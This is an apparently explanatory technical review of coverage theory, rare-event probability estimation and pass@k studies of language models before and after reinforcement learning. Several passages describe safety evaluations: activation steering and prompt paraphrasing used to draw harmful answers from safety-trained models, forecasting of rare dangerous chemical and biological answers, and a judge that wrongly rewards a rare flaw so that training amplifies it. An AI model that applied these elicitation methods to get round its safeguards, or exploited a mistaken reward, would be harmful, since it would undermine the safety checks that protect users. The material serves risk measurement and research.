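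KL divergence can still be infinite when coverage is good. Suppose a response makes up one in 1,000 of the data and the training set has 500 examples. The response has a 61 percent chance of never appearing. If it doesn't appear, the model that best fits the examples gives it a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite, but the coverage failure is only 0.1 percent at every N. With many thousands of examples, the estimated probability would probably be within a factor of 2 of the truth, and Cov₂ would then be zero. Chen and colleagues combine the two cases to show that the coverage failure is at most about log(1/δ)/n, where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

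### The coverage principle

Theorem 4.1 extends this argument to language models. It assumes that the model class Π contains the data distribution and that training finds the model in Π with the highest likelihood on n examples. For N of at least 8, leaving out constants, the coverage failure Cov_N(π_D ‖ π̂) is then at most the sum of two terms:

- the fine term, (1/log N) · min over ε of [log 𝒩(Π, ε)/n + ε];
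- the coarse term, [log 𝒩(Π, c·log N) + log(1/δ)]/n.

Here c is a constant, and 𝒩(Π, α) measures the size of the class Π. It is the number of representative models needed so that every model in Π has log-probabilities within α of some representative's on every response.

The fine term counts models as distinct even when they differ only slightly, so it is usually larger for rich classes, but it shrinks as N grows. The coarse term counts two models as the same unless their probabilities differ by a factor of about N^c. It accounts for rare responses that the training set missed. Neither term contains the length H explicitly.

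The proof relies on the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalizes poor coverage. If a model gives a training example less than 1/1,000 of its true probability, its log-likelihood on that example is more than 6.9 below that of the data distribution. If this happens on 1 percent of 10,000 examples, the total shortfall is at least about 690. The data distribution is itself one of the candidate models, so training can select the bad model only if it makes up this shortfall on other examples. It could do that only by fitting chance patterns, and the size of the model class limits how much it can gain that way. The bound doesn't depend on response length because the proof never has to bound the total KL divergence.

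The bound can still depend on length through the size of the class. For linear models with few features, this dependence is only logarithmic, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens adds 2.3 to a factor in the bound, whereas the lower limit on KL divergence above grows tenfold. For linear models with very many features, Chen and colleagues replace H with a measure of how much the next token varies given the text so far. This measure is small if most tokens are nearly predictable and only a few are real choices. If the number of real choices grows with length, the amount of data needed can grow too.

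The theorem also assumes perfect optimization. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which updates on one example at a time, the coverage failure after T steps can remain on the order of H/(T·log N). Some prompts produce gradients that grow with response length, which forces small steps and makes the model learn slowly on other prompts. Limiting the size of each gradient removes this dependence on length.

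### Experiments with paths through graphs

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of length by training small transformers to find paths through layered graphs. The graphs had 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers, and a response listed the nodes on the path. At every length, 94 percent of the graphs had one valid path, which the models learned quickly. In another 5 percent, half the layers had two usable nodes, and a complicated rule determined which one appeared in the training data. The last 1 percent had 16 valid paths, and the training data contained a random selection from them.

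After training, KL divergence grew linearly with length, but the coverage profile at N = 16 was about the same for all three lengths. The hard graphs account for the difference because they add to the KL divergence without changing the share of responses that the model covers badly.

The design partly guarantees this result, because it fixes the share of hard graphs. On the 5 percent with the complicated rule, a model that guesses at each choice would match the data's path once in 16 tries with 8 layers, once in 256 with 16, and once in 4,096 with 24. These graphs all count as failures in the profile at N = 16, so the profile doesn't change with length. A learner that needed to solve them would still need exponentially more draws as layers are added.

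A second experiment concerned which checkpoint to use for further training. In the fine-tuning data, 90 percent of the graphs followed one rule for choosing a path and 10 percent followed the opposite rule, and the model couldn't distinguish the two kinds. KL divergence fell throughout training, but coverage was best partway through and then got worse.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the model only has to choose between the two rules.

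| Probability given to the common rule | KL divergence | Cov₄ | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 99.6% |
| 90% | 0.33 | 10% | 95.7% |

Matching the 90/10 mix halves the KL divergence, but on a tenth of the graphs it makes the right path ten times rarer than it should be.

Nobody can compute the coverage profile directly from text because it depends on the unknown data distribution, so Chen and colleagues run a tournament between checkpoints. For each checkpoint and each rival, they count the held-out examples to which the rival assigns at least N times the probability that the checkpoint does. They then choose the checkpoint whose highest count against any rival is lowest. This checkpoint did better on pass@N than the one with the lowest KL divergence. They suggest using this method to choose starting points for reinforcement learning, although their experiment measured only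 repeated sampling.

### What the data must already cover

All these results concern coverage of the pretraining data. To connect them to a task, Chen and colleagues assume that the data contains good responses to the task reasonably often. If 10 percent of the data's responses to a prompt are correct, a coverage failure of ε on the data becomes a failure of about 10ε on the task, with N ten times as large.

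For the one-in-a-million behavior, the multiplier is a million. A model could miss the behavior completely and add only 0.0001 percentage points to its coverage failure on the data. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the behavior without well over a million examples. It explains how pretraining can give a model good coverage of common kinds of long responses, but it is of little use for responses that are rare in the data.

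### Coverage one token at a time

A learner can also avoid depending on the full product of ratios by exploring one step at a time. Foster and colleagues measure token-level coverage by C_cond(π*), the largest ratio of the optimal policy's probability for a next token to the reference model's, over all prompts and partial responses. C_cond(π*) can be at most 2 even when the ratio for the whole response is 2^H.

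The size of this advantage depends on how success builds up along a response. With right-or-wrong rewards and a very light penalty, the optimal policy is close to the reference model restricted to correct responses. By Bayes' rule, the density ratio for each token is then the chance of eventual success after that token divided by the chance before it. Along a correct response, these ratios multiply to 1/p, where p is the reference model's overall chance of success. If p is one in a million, the product is a million. It could come from 20 tokens that each double the chance of success, which would make C_cond about 2. If it came instead from one unlikely token that turns near-certain failure into certain success, C_cond would be a million and token-level exploration would gain nothing.

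Theorem 5.1 gives an algorithm whose computation depends on C_cond instead of C(π*). The algorithm fits a policy for each position, from the last to the first. It also collects informative partial responses and returns to them to sample continuations. The number of reward queries is polynomial in the number of features and the length, with no coverage term. The number of draws is polynomial in C_cond and the number of reward queries. The earlier lower bound on draws applies to a learner that samples only whole responses, so it doesn't cover this algorithm.

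Unlike SpannerSampling, the theorem also assumes that the optimal policy is a linear softmax policy at every token. A linear reward doesn't ensure this, because the value of a token depends on an average over everything that could follow it, and that average may not be linear in the features. Foster and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept, with a much worse dependence on other quantities than SpannerSampling. They add that a step can be longer than a token, such as a lemma in a proof, because the theorem's bounds don't depend on the number of possible steps.

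### Why restarting helps

*ExTra* (2026) explains why restarting from a partial response can help. A model's overall chance of success is its chance of success after each opening, averaged over all the openings it might write. Unless every opening is equally good, some are better than average. If 1 percent of openings lead to success 10 percent of the time and the rest never do, a success takes 1,000 attempts on average when starting from scratch, but 10 when restarting from a good opening.

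This calculation assumes that the learner already knows a good opening. In Rege's 41-token example with the growing reward, the base model's slight preference for the right token supplies that knowledge at every step but the last. If the learner can get exact probabilities for responses of its own choosing, it can find the first 40 tokens without sampling, by comparing the four options for each token, which takes 160 scores. The base model gives every option for the last token the same probability, so the learner can identify the right one only from the reward.

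When the base model doesn't reveal which openings are good, the learner has to find out some other way. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) compares restarting from random points with restarting only from points where a different next step would clearly help. Let p be the share of such points in the model's own responses. Under the paper's bounds, targeted restarts need p² times as many samples as random ones, and the guaranteed improvement per update is 1/(2p) times as large. At p = 0.1, that means a hundredth of the samples and five times the guaranteed improvement. The theory assumes an oracle that recognizes such points, and finding each one takes about 1/p checks. As with SpannerSampling, poor coverage adds checks instead of more resource-intensive evaluations.

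### Tests of restarts in training

Samanta and colleagues use the model itself in place of the oracle. When a response fails, the model identifies its first wrong step, and training samples several new continuations from just before it. Only the new tokens affect the update. This method beat GRPO across ten benchmarks of mathematics, science, strategy and common sense. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it learned two to three times as fast as both GRPO and a version that restarted from random steps, and it reached a higher pass rate. The comparison with random restarts suggests that where the model restarts matters a great deal. Continuations from error-free openings were correct nearly twice as often as those from openings that contained a mistake.

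Two other methods address problems that the model almost never solves, where GRPO gets no signal. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) starts the model partway through a reasoning trace and adjusts how much of the trace it supplies, aiming for a success rate near one half, where right-or-wrong rewards vary most. On hard mathematics problems with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, ordinary GRPO leveled off once it had exhausted the problems it could already partly solve, while the new method kept improving. The tests used held-out problems without any supplied text, so the model had learned more than how to finish a partial solution.

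*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) trains on openings from correct solutions found earlier by repeatedly sampling the base model and keeping the successes. When coverage is poor, this search takes many samples. Reusing the openings means later training doesn't have to repeat the search, but it can't supply a first solution to a problem that the base model has never solved.

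## Measuring how much probability a base model gives to a behavior

The fact that a base model has never solved a problem means little unless we know how many attempts it made. After 100 failures in a row, the true success rate might be one in 200 or one in a billion, and only in the first case would ordinary sampling soon produce a success for training to reward. Nobody can compute the theoretical measures, C(π*) and the coverage profile, for a real model, but experimenters can estimate p, the probability that the model's response to a given prompt shows a given behavior. With a right-or-wrong reward, p and β together determine the optimal policy's density ratio, as in the one-in-a-million example.

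### Counting successes

The simplest method is to draw N responses and count the successes, C. The obvious estimate of pass@k puts C/N in place of p in the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, but the result is too low on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced the estimator that most papers now use:

pass@k ≈ 1 − (N − C choose k)/(N choose k).

The fraction is the share of possible groups of k responses, taken from the N, that contain no success. Each group is k independent draws, so it contains no success with probability (1 − p)^k. Averaging over the groups doesn't change that expected value, so the estimator is unbiased for any N of at least k. The obvious estimate, which substitutes C/N for p, is biased because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, so random errors in C/N raise the estimated chance of failure on average.

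Suppose one of ten sampled responses is correct. Of the 252 possible groups of five, 126 leave out the correct response, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50 percent. Using the observed 10 percent success rate directly gives 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent.

An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives the exact variance from the overlap between groups. Two groups of k responses that share j responses both fail with probability (1 − p)^(2k−j), and the variance is the average of this over all pairs of groups, minus (1 − p)^(2k). If p is 10 percent, the true pass@5 is 41 percent, and an estimate from ten draws has a standard error of 33 percentage points. The paper estimates the standard error by putting the observed success rate into this formula. With no successes, the result is zero, which is badly misleading for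 rare behaviors.

*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends drawing two to four times as many responses as the largest k of interest. Averaging over many problems reduces noise in the estimate. For a benchmark of 974 coding problems, the paper calculates worst-case 95 percent margins of 1.4 and 2.0 points in two settings. With the same sampling on 30 problems, the margins would be about 8 and 11 points.

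### When there are no successes

Seeing a behavior at least once with 95 percent probability takes about 3/p draws. Measuring its probability takes many more.

| p | Draws for a 95% chance of one success | Draws for a standard error of 10% of p |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 300 | 9,900 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 100 million |

The same calculation gives an upper bound when every draw fails. After 10,000 failures, the 95 percent upper bound on p is about 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is often too loose to be useful. For example, at β = 0.1 the adoption threshold for a gain of 1 is one in 22,000, so p could still be on either side of it. Lowering the bound to the threshold would take about 66,000 failures at β = 0.1 and 1.5 billion at β = 0.05.

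*Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes a Bayesian alternative that extends Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates p as (C + 1)/(N + 2). The estimate is never zero and comes with an uncertainty, but with no successes it depends heavily on the prior. Laplace's rule assumes that all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely, so p starts with only a one-in-a-million chance of being below one in a million. After 10,000 failures, that chance is still only about 1 percent.

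### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws responses from a second model, the proposal q, that shows the behavior more often. It corrects for the difference by counting each success as π_base(y|x)/q(y|x) instead of 1, and each failure as 0. The average over all draws has expected value p.

Suppose p is 10⁻⁴ and the proposal shows the behavior 10 percent of the time, with the same mix of wordings as the base model. Each success then counts as 0.001, and 500 draws give an estimate with a standard error of about 13 percent of p. Drawing 500 samples from the base model would instead give no successes 95 percent of the time.

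The ideal proposal is the base model restricted to responses that show the behavior. This distribution is also the small-β limit of the Gibbs policy for a right-or-wrong reward, so a good proposal resembles a model that has already learned the behavior.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, built proposals for importance sampling by activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activations to push it toward harmful answers. They tested the method on five safety-trained models and 313 harmful requests, comparing 1,000 weighted samples with 10,000 ordinary ones. Importance sampling matched the ordinary estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, the comparison left out requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary samples, so it can't confirm the smallest estimates, one of which was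 5 × 10⁻¹².

Importance sampling can fail without obvious signs. Suppose 90 percent of a behavior's probability belongs to wordings that the proposal almost never produces. Most runs will miss those wordings and give an estimate of about a tenth of the true probability. The estimate may still look precise, because the successes they find may have similar weights. If the proposal gives the missed wordings zero probability, more draws will not correct the error.

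Long responses also make the weights more uneven, because each weight is a product over tokens. If the log-ratio at each of 200 tokens varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, 10,000 draws are only about as informative as three equally weighted ones. Angell and colleagues reduce this variation by mixing the original model into the proposal and by switching back to the original model after the first few tokens, so later tokens don't change the weight.

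### Moving gradually toward rare responses

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) gives each response a numerical score φ and samples from distributions proportional to π_base(y|x)·e^(−λφ), changing λ in steps. This is the Gibbs formula again, with −λφ in place of r/β. The sampling procedure is much the same cut-and-regenerate procedure as in Karan and Du's power sampling. The samples from all values of λ are then combined to estimate probabilities under the original model, so the method doesn't need a single good proposal.

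The test estimated how often an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories wrote text that was very hard to read. With about 400 million generated tokens for each method, this approach estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could reach. Doubling the number of sampling steps changed some estimates for the rarest text by nearly their full value, so those estimates are reliable only to an order of magnitude.

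The method needs a score that rises gradually as answers get closer to the behavior. If a grader only marks complete answers right or wrong, the sampler gets no guidance until it finds a right one, and training has the same problem.

### Estimating from a model's internals

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for ways to estimate an event's probability without finding an example of it. They studied how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top prediction. For three small transformers, they established the true probabilities with 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs and chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then gave each estimation method a budget of 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls.

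Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the activations just before the model's output layer and splits each into two parts. It treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimated probability is the share of these that produce the target token. QLD beat the equivalent of direct sampling, but two importance-sampling methods that searched for inputs that make the token more likely did better.

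*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that the ranking of the methods depends on how errors are scored. The importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates using known true probabilities, which wouldn't be available in practice. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method moves activations toward the event in stages and multiplies the chances of passing each stage, so nine stages with a 10 percent chance each would give 10⁻⁹. Its estimates were less biased than QLD's but more scattered. It did better under most measures that treat over- and underestimates alike, while QLD did better under measures that penalize underestimates more.

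For preference training, coverage concerns random responses to a fixed prompt, and these are often hundreds of tokens long. Neither paper measures this, because both vary the input and look at one deterministic token. Knowing a behavior's probability also doesn't provide an example to train on. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. The probability of any particular output is easy to estimate, but finding an input that produces it is computationally infeasible.

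### Extrapolating from the most susceptible prompts

A developer may also want to know whether a behavior will appear anywhere in a much larger set of prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate p for each prompt in a small set and extrapolate from the highest values. They assume that −log p for the top one-in-n prompt falls as a power of n and fit the curve to the ten highest probabilities.

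For example, suppose −log p is 16 for the top prompt in 100 and 8 for the top prompt in 1,000, so p rises from about 10⁻⁷ to 0.0003. If −log p keeps halving with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, p is 1.8 percent for the top prompt in 10,000 and 13.5 percent for the top prompt in 100,000.

They tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. They used the probability of one specific harmful answer, which a model can compute in a single pass, as a substitute for the probability of the whole behavior. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A log-normal fit had an average error of 2.4 orders of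 magnitude and underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for their method.

In a smaller test that sampled whole responses and checked them for a keyword, the average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude. All the forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. They are also sensitive to which prompts are in the test set, because the fit uses only ten points.

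For training, such a forecast indicates whether at least a few prompts will produce the behavior often enough to reward, but not how many prompts have almost no coverage.

### Power laws in repeated sampling

Prompts with almost no coverage determine how pass@k grows at large k. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured the share of problems with at least one correct response among up to 10,000 responses per problem. On a set of competitive programming problems, this share rose from 0.02 to 7.1 percent for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The logarithm of the share often followed a power law in the number of attempts, although the fit was visibly worse on formal mathematics. All the Pythia models tested on the programming problems solved none of them in 10,000 attempts per problem.

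*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is surprising. On a problem with success rate p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. A power law appears only in the average over problems with very different values of p. The table shows the chance of failure when problems are split equally among three success rates.

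| Attempts | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 75% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% | 42% |
| 1,000 | Near 0 | 0.004% | 37% | 12% |
| 10,000 | Near 0 | Near 0 | 0.005% | 0.0015% |

The average failure rate falls slowly as long as some problems remain hard, then drops sharply once k is large enough that even the hardest problems are usually solved. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power law k^(−b) continues indefinitely only if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). For instance, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is 1/(k + 1). Their account also explains why, when researchers tried to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model give harmful answers, its failures to comply fell faster than any power law. This happened because every prompt succeeded within the sampling budget. *A Simple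 Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) instead derives power-law behavior from a simple statistical model of memorization.

Schaeffer and colleagues also use the distribution of p to forecast the curve. They fit a distribution to the number of successes on each problem, grouping together all probabilities too small to measure. On artificial data, this method's relative error in estimating the exponent b was about a tenth of that from fitting the curve directly. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a related fitting method consistently gives estimates that are too low, because it uses wider bins for small values.

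After 10,000 failures on a problem, no fit can distinguish p = 10⁻⁹ from p = 0. The forecast depends on the assumed shape of the distribution of p near zero, where the data are least informative.

### What counts as the behavior?

All these methods rely on a grader, and the grader's error rate can be larger than the probability being measured. If a grader wrongly accepts one response in 1,000, a one-in-a-million behavior will appear about 1,000 times as common as it is. Graders can also reject correct responses. Brown and colleagues found that 35 of 122 programming problems had test suites that failed at least one known correct solution. In a set of school math problems, Llama-3-70B-Instruct was marked wrong on all 10,000 attempts at only one problem, and the answer key for that problem was incorrect.

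Methods that search for rare responses are especially likely to find a grader's mistakes. Many of the responses that Dorman and colleagues' readability score rated hardest to read were strings of repeated syllables rather than sophisticated prose.

A correct final answer can also come from bad reasoning. When answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 64 percent chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) therefore checks the reasoning in some responses by hand. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts a response only if its reasoning is also correct. Another language model checks each response several times, and the paper reports results for requiring at least one, most or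 all of the checks to approve. This excludes many lucky guesses but adds the checking model's errors. But guessing isn't always a serious problem. Brown and colleagues checked 105 correct answers to school math problems and found valid reasoning in more than 90 percent.

The wording of the prompt can change p by orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the most effective paraphrase raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 percent. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect somewhat, but p measured on one wording is clearly a poor predictor of p on another. To predict a training run, researchers should measure p on the prompts the run will use.

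Sampling settings matter for the same reason. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 reduces a token's probability from 2 percent to about 0.15 percent if only one other token is possible. If a response needs three such tokens, its probability falls by a factor of more than 2,000. Nucleus sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a chosen total probability such as 95 percent, and gives the rest a probability of zero. It can therefore rule out a rare response that the model would eventually produce without truncation.

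Averages over prompts can also hide poor coverage. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time on every prompt has the same average pass@1 as one that succeeds 10 percent of the time on half the prompts and once in 10 million on the rest. With 128 attempts per prompt, the first model succeeds on nearly all the prompts and the second on half. The expected number of draws until a success, averaged over prompts, is 20 for the first model and about 5 million for the second. Reporting the distribution of p across prompts, including how many had no successes, would show the difference.

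### Rare behaviors nobody wants

The same measurements apply to harmful responses, which standard evaluations can easily miss. Angell and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answer each request once with greedy decoding, and their grader marked 1.6 percent of the answers as harmful. When they drew 10,000 random samples per request, the grader marked at least one answer as harmful for 74 percent of the requests. With so many samples, grader mistakes could account for some of the increase.

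Rare flaws also matter because training can amplify them if the judge mistakenly rewards them. Suppose a flaw appears in one of every 10,000 base model responses, and the judge gives responses with the flaw a reward 0.5 higher than the others. At β = 0.05, 69 percent of the optimal policy's responses would have the flaw. An evaluation of 1,000 responses from the base model would miss it 90 percent of the time, but a training run that sampled a million responses would encounter it about 100 times, even if it never became more common.

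## What repeated sampling shows about models before and after reinforcement learning

Researchers can draw many responses from a model before and after training to check whether training made any new problems solvable. Nearly all these comparisons use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer or runs tests on code, because people can't judge millions of responses. If training only sharpens the base model, the trained model should solve more problems when each model gets one attempt per problem, but this lead should disappear as the number of attempts, k, grows.

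### The crossover

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues found a stronger effect. The trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the base models solved more after tens or hundreds of attempts. The mathematics tests compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with versions that the SimpleRL-Zoo project had trained using GRPO. Each model made 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem, depending on the benchmark. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. The same pattern appeared on coding problems and on mathematics problems with images.

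Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves, without a KL penalty, and followed its scores on 821 held-out olympiad-style problems.

| GRPO steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps produced most of the gain in pass@1 with little loss in pass@256. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3 points but lowered pass@256 by more than 4 points.

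The trained models also solved very few problems that their base models missed. On AIME 2024, one trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems, and its base model solved the same 19 plus four others. In a sample of coding problems, another trained model solved 20, all but one of which its base model also solved. Training can raise scores at large k, however, as a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning beat its base model at every k.

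### Which problems training gains and loses

A small change in pass@k can hide many gains and losses that cancel out. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore compared models question by question. They sampled each model up to 8,192 times per mathematics question and up to 16,384 times on some logic puzzles, and recorded whether any of its answers was correct.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
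|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Chance alone would produce some gains and losses, because a model that solves a question about once in 10,000 attempts may or may not solve it in a given set of samples. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses, and the ProRL and Skywork losses outnumber the gains by far too much for chance to explain. The Phi-4 result could be due to chance, because if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time.

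The ProRL result is especially important because NVIDIA's ProRL project is the main example of the opposing view, and four people worked on both the paper and ProRL. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 93.3 percent of problems within 8,192 attempts, while the first version of ProRL solved 83.3 percent, or three fewer problems.

### Testing whether a crossover is real

Many published crossovers depend on very few problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can do, after a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's pass@64 fell from 66.7 to 63.3 percent, a drop of one problem on a 30-problem benchmark.

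*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) develops a stricter test. Scores at neighboring values of k come from the same responses, so separate error bars at each k can't establish that two curves cross. Yang instead calculates one confidence band for the whole curve of differences between the two models. A crossover counts only if the band lies entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger one.

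Yang applied the test to nine public models with response limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens. Only one passed, narrowly, and it failed after a correction for testing several models. The nine included the four SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues had used. The curves visibly crossed for all four, but three of the crossings could be due to chance. Those three may still be real, because the test often misses small losses even with 1,000 problems.

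Response limits also distort the comparison, because a response that runs out of tokens counts as wrong and base models tend to write longer responses. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one 1.5-billion-parameter base model ran out on 31 percent of its responses, while its trained version, DeepScaleR, ran out on 12 percent. The two models' curves crossed, with statistical support, at 32,000 tokens but not at 8,000. Yang then compared four trained models with their base models on 1,060 new competition problems at the longer limit.

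| Trained model | Pass@1, before and after | Change in pass@128 | Where the trained model first falls behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 60%, 68% | −2.0 points | k between 11 and 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 60%, 72% | −2.1 points | k between 12 and 63 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 74%, 80% | +0.8 points | No supported loss |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 74%, 78% | −0.1 points | No supported loss |

The Invisible Leash reports that both 7-billion-parameter models lose more problems than they gain, but it made thousands of attempts on many questions and covered a wider range of tasks. The two sets of results are compatible if those models lose mainly problems that their base models solve very rarely.

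Yang also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in several ways and sampled up to 4,096 attempts at each of 3,000 new problems. All four GRPO versions, one of them with a weak KL penalty, fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts per problem and stayed behind as attempts increased. A version trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

### Why training loses problems

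With a right-or-wrong reward, the Gibbs policy that maximizes the penalized objective multiplies the odds of success on every problem by e^(1/β), so it would match or beat the base model at every k. These losses must therefore come from how training proceeds and how training on one problem affects others. They also occur on the training problems, where Yue and colleagues found that pass@256 fell from 67.2 to 64.3 percent.

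Training can have very different effects on problems of equal difficulty. Yang describes two AIME problems that a base model solved in 14 of 128 attempts each. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. On average, training helped with hard problems. The loss at large k came from 2 to 3 percent of the problems the base model had solved. On these, the trained model settled on a single wrong answer, often the base model's most common mistake. Even when Yang supplied up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, the trained model failed to recover on most of these problems.

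Sharpening could produce this split. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 10 percent of the time, and training squares its answer probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. If all the wrong responses give the same answer, the correct answer's probability falls to 1.2 percent. If they are spread evenly over 90 different answers, it rises to 53 percent. Rewarding correct answers counteracts the drop in the first case, but a training run that samples only a few responses per problem may not produce enough correct ones to reward.

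Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the loss of diversity to continued training on problems the model can already solve. A model that succeeds once in eight attempts will almost certainly succeed within 256, so further training on that problem can't improve pass@256 but can still narrow the model's range of solutions. In their run with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3 to 37.7 percent but lowered pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

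A further experiment updated the model only on problems where all eight sampled responses had failed. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from these problems, but this version lowered the probability of the wrong responses. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The full method, which gives most of the weight to these problems, raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3 to 63.3 percent, or three more problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks it changed pass@256 by less than half a point, so it mostly prevented losses.

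### The case for new abilities

Chen, Zheng and colleagues also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary training, although the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Some of these gains may be luck, since a model that solves a problem 0.2 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of failing it 256 times in a row.

Defenders of reinforcement learning often object that most runs are too short. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) cites the argument that developers typically stop after a few hundred steps, before a model has had time to find anything new. ProRL was an attempt to train for much longer. *Scaling Up RL* describes how NVIDIA trained a model in the same series. The developers started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trained it on about 136,000 problems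 in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Training took eight successive runs and about 16,000 GPU-hours, and the developers reset the reference model several times. Average pass@1 rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 points on logic puzzles.

Longer and broader training brought some gains that persist at large k. In The Invisible Leash, 39 of the 48 questions that ProRL gained were outside mathematics. On three types of puzzle, including one that asks for a coloring of a 20-node graph, ProRL still led at the largest number of attempts tested. More often, the base model caught up. On a harder graph-coloring task, ProRL solved 96 percent of questions in one attempt and the base model solved 12 percent, but both reached 100 percent within 2,048 attempts. The clearest gains came on tasks where the base model started out weak, and ordinary mathematics benchmarks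 are least informative about those tasks.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) present stronger evidence from an artificial task. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols one rule at a time, then used GRPO to reward it for reducing a string to a target symbol within 256 tokens. At the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After training, the model solved such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several rules into one valid step, which made its solutions short enough to fit within the token limit.

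Sixty percent of the model's training problems had ordinary solutions that fit the limit, and the solutions to the rest were only one or two steps too long. By solving these problems, the model learned shortcuts that it could then use on harder ones, so it didn't have to find complete solutions to the hardest problems by chance. A base model's success rate on a hard problem can therefore be a poor guide to what training will achieve if easier problems teach the same steps.

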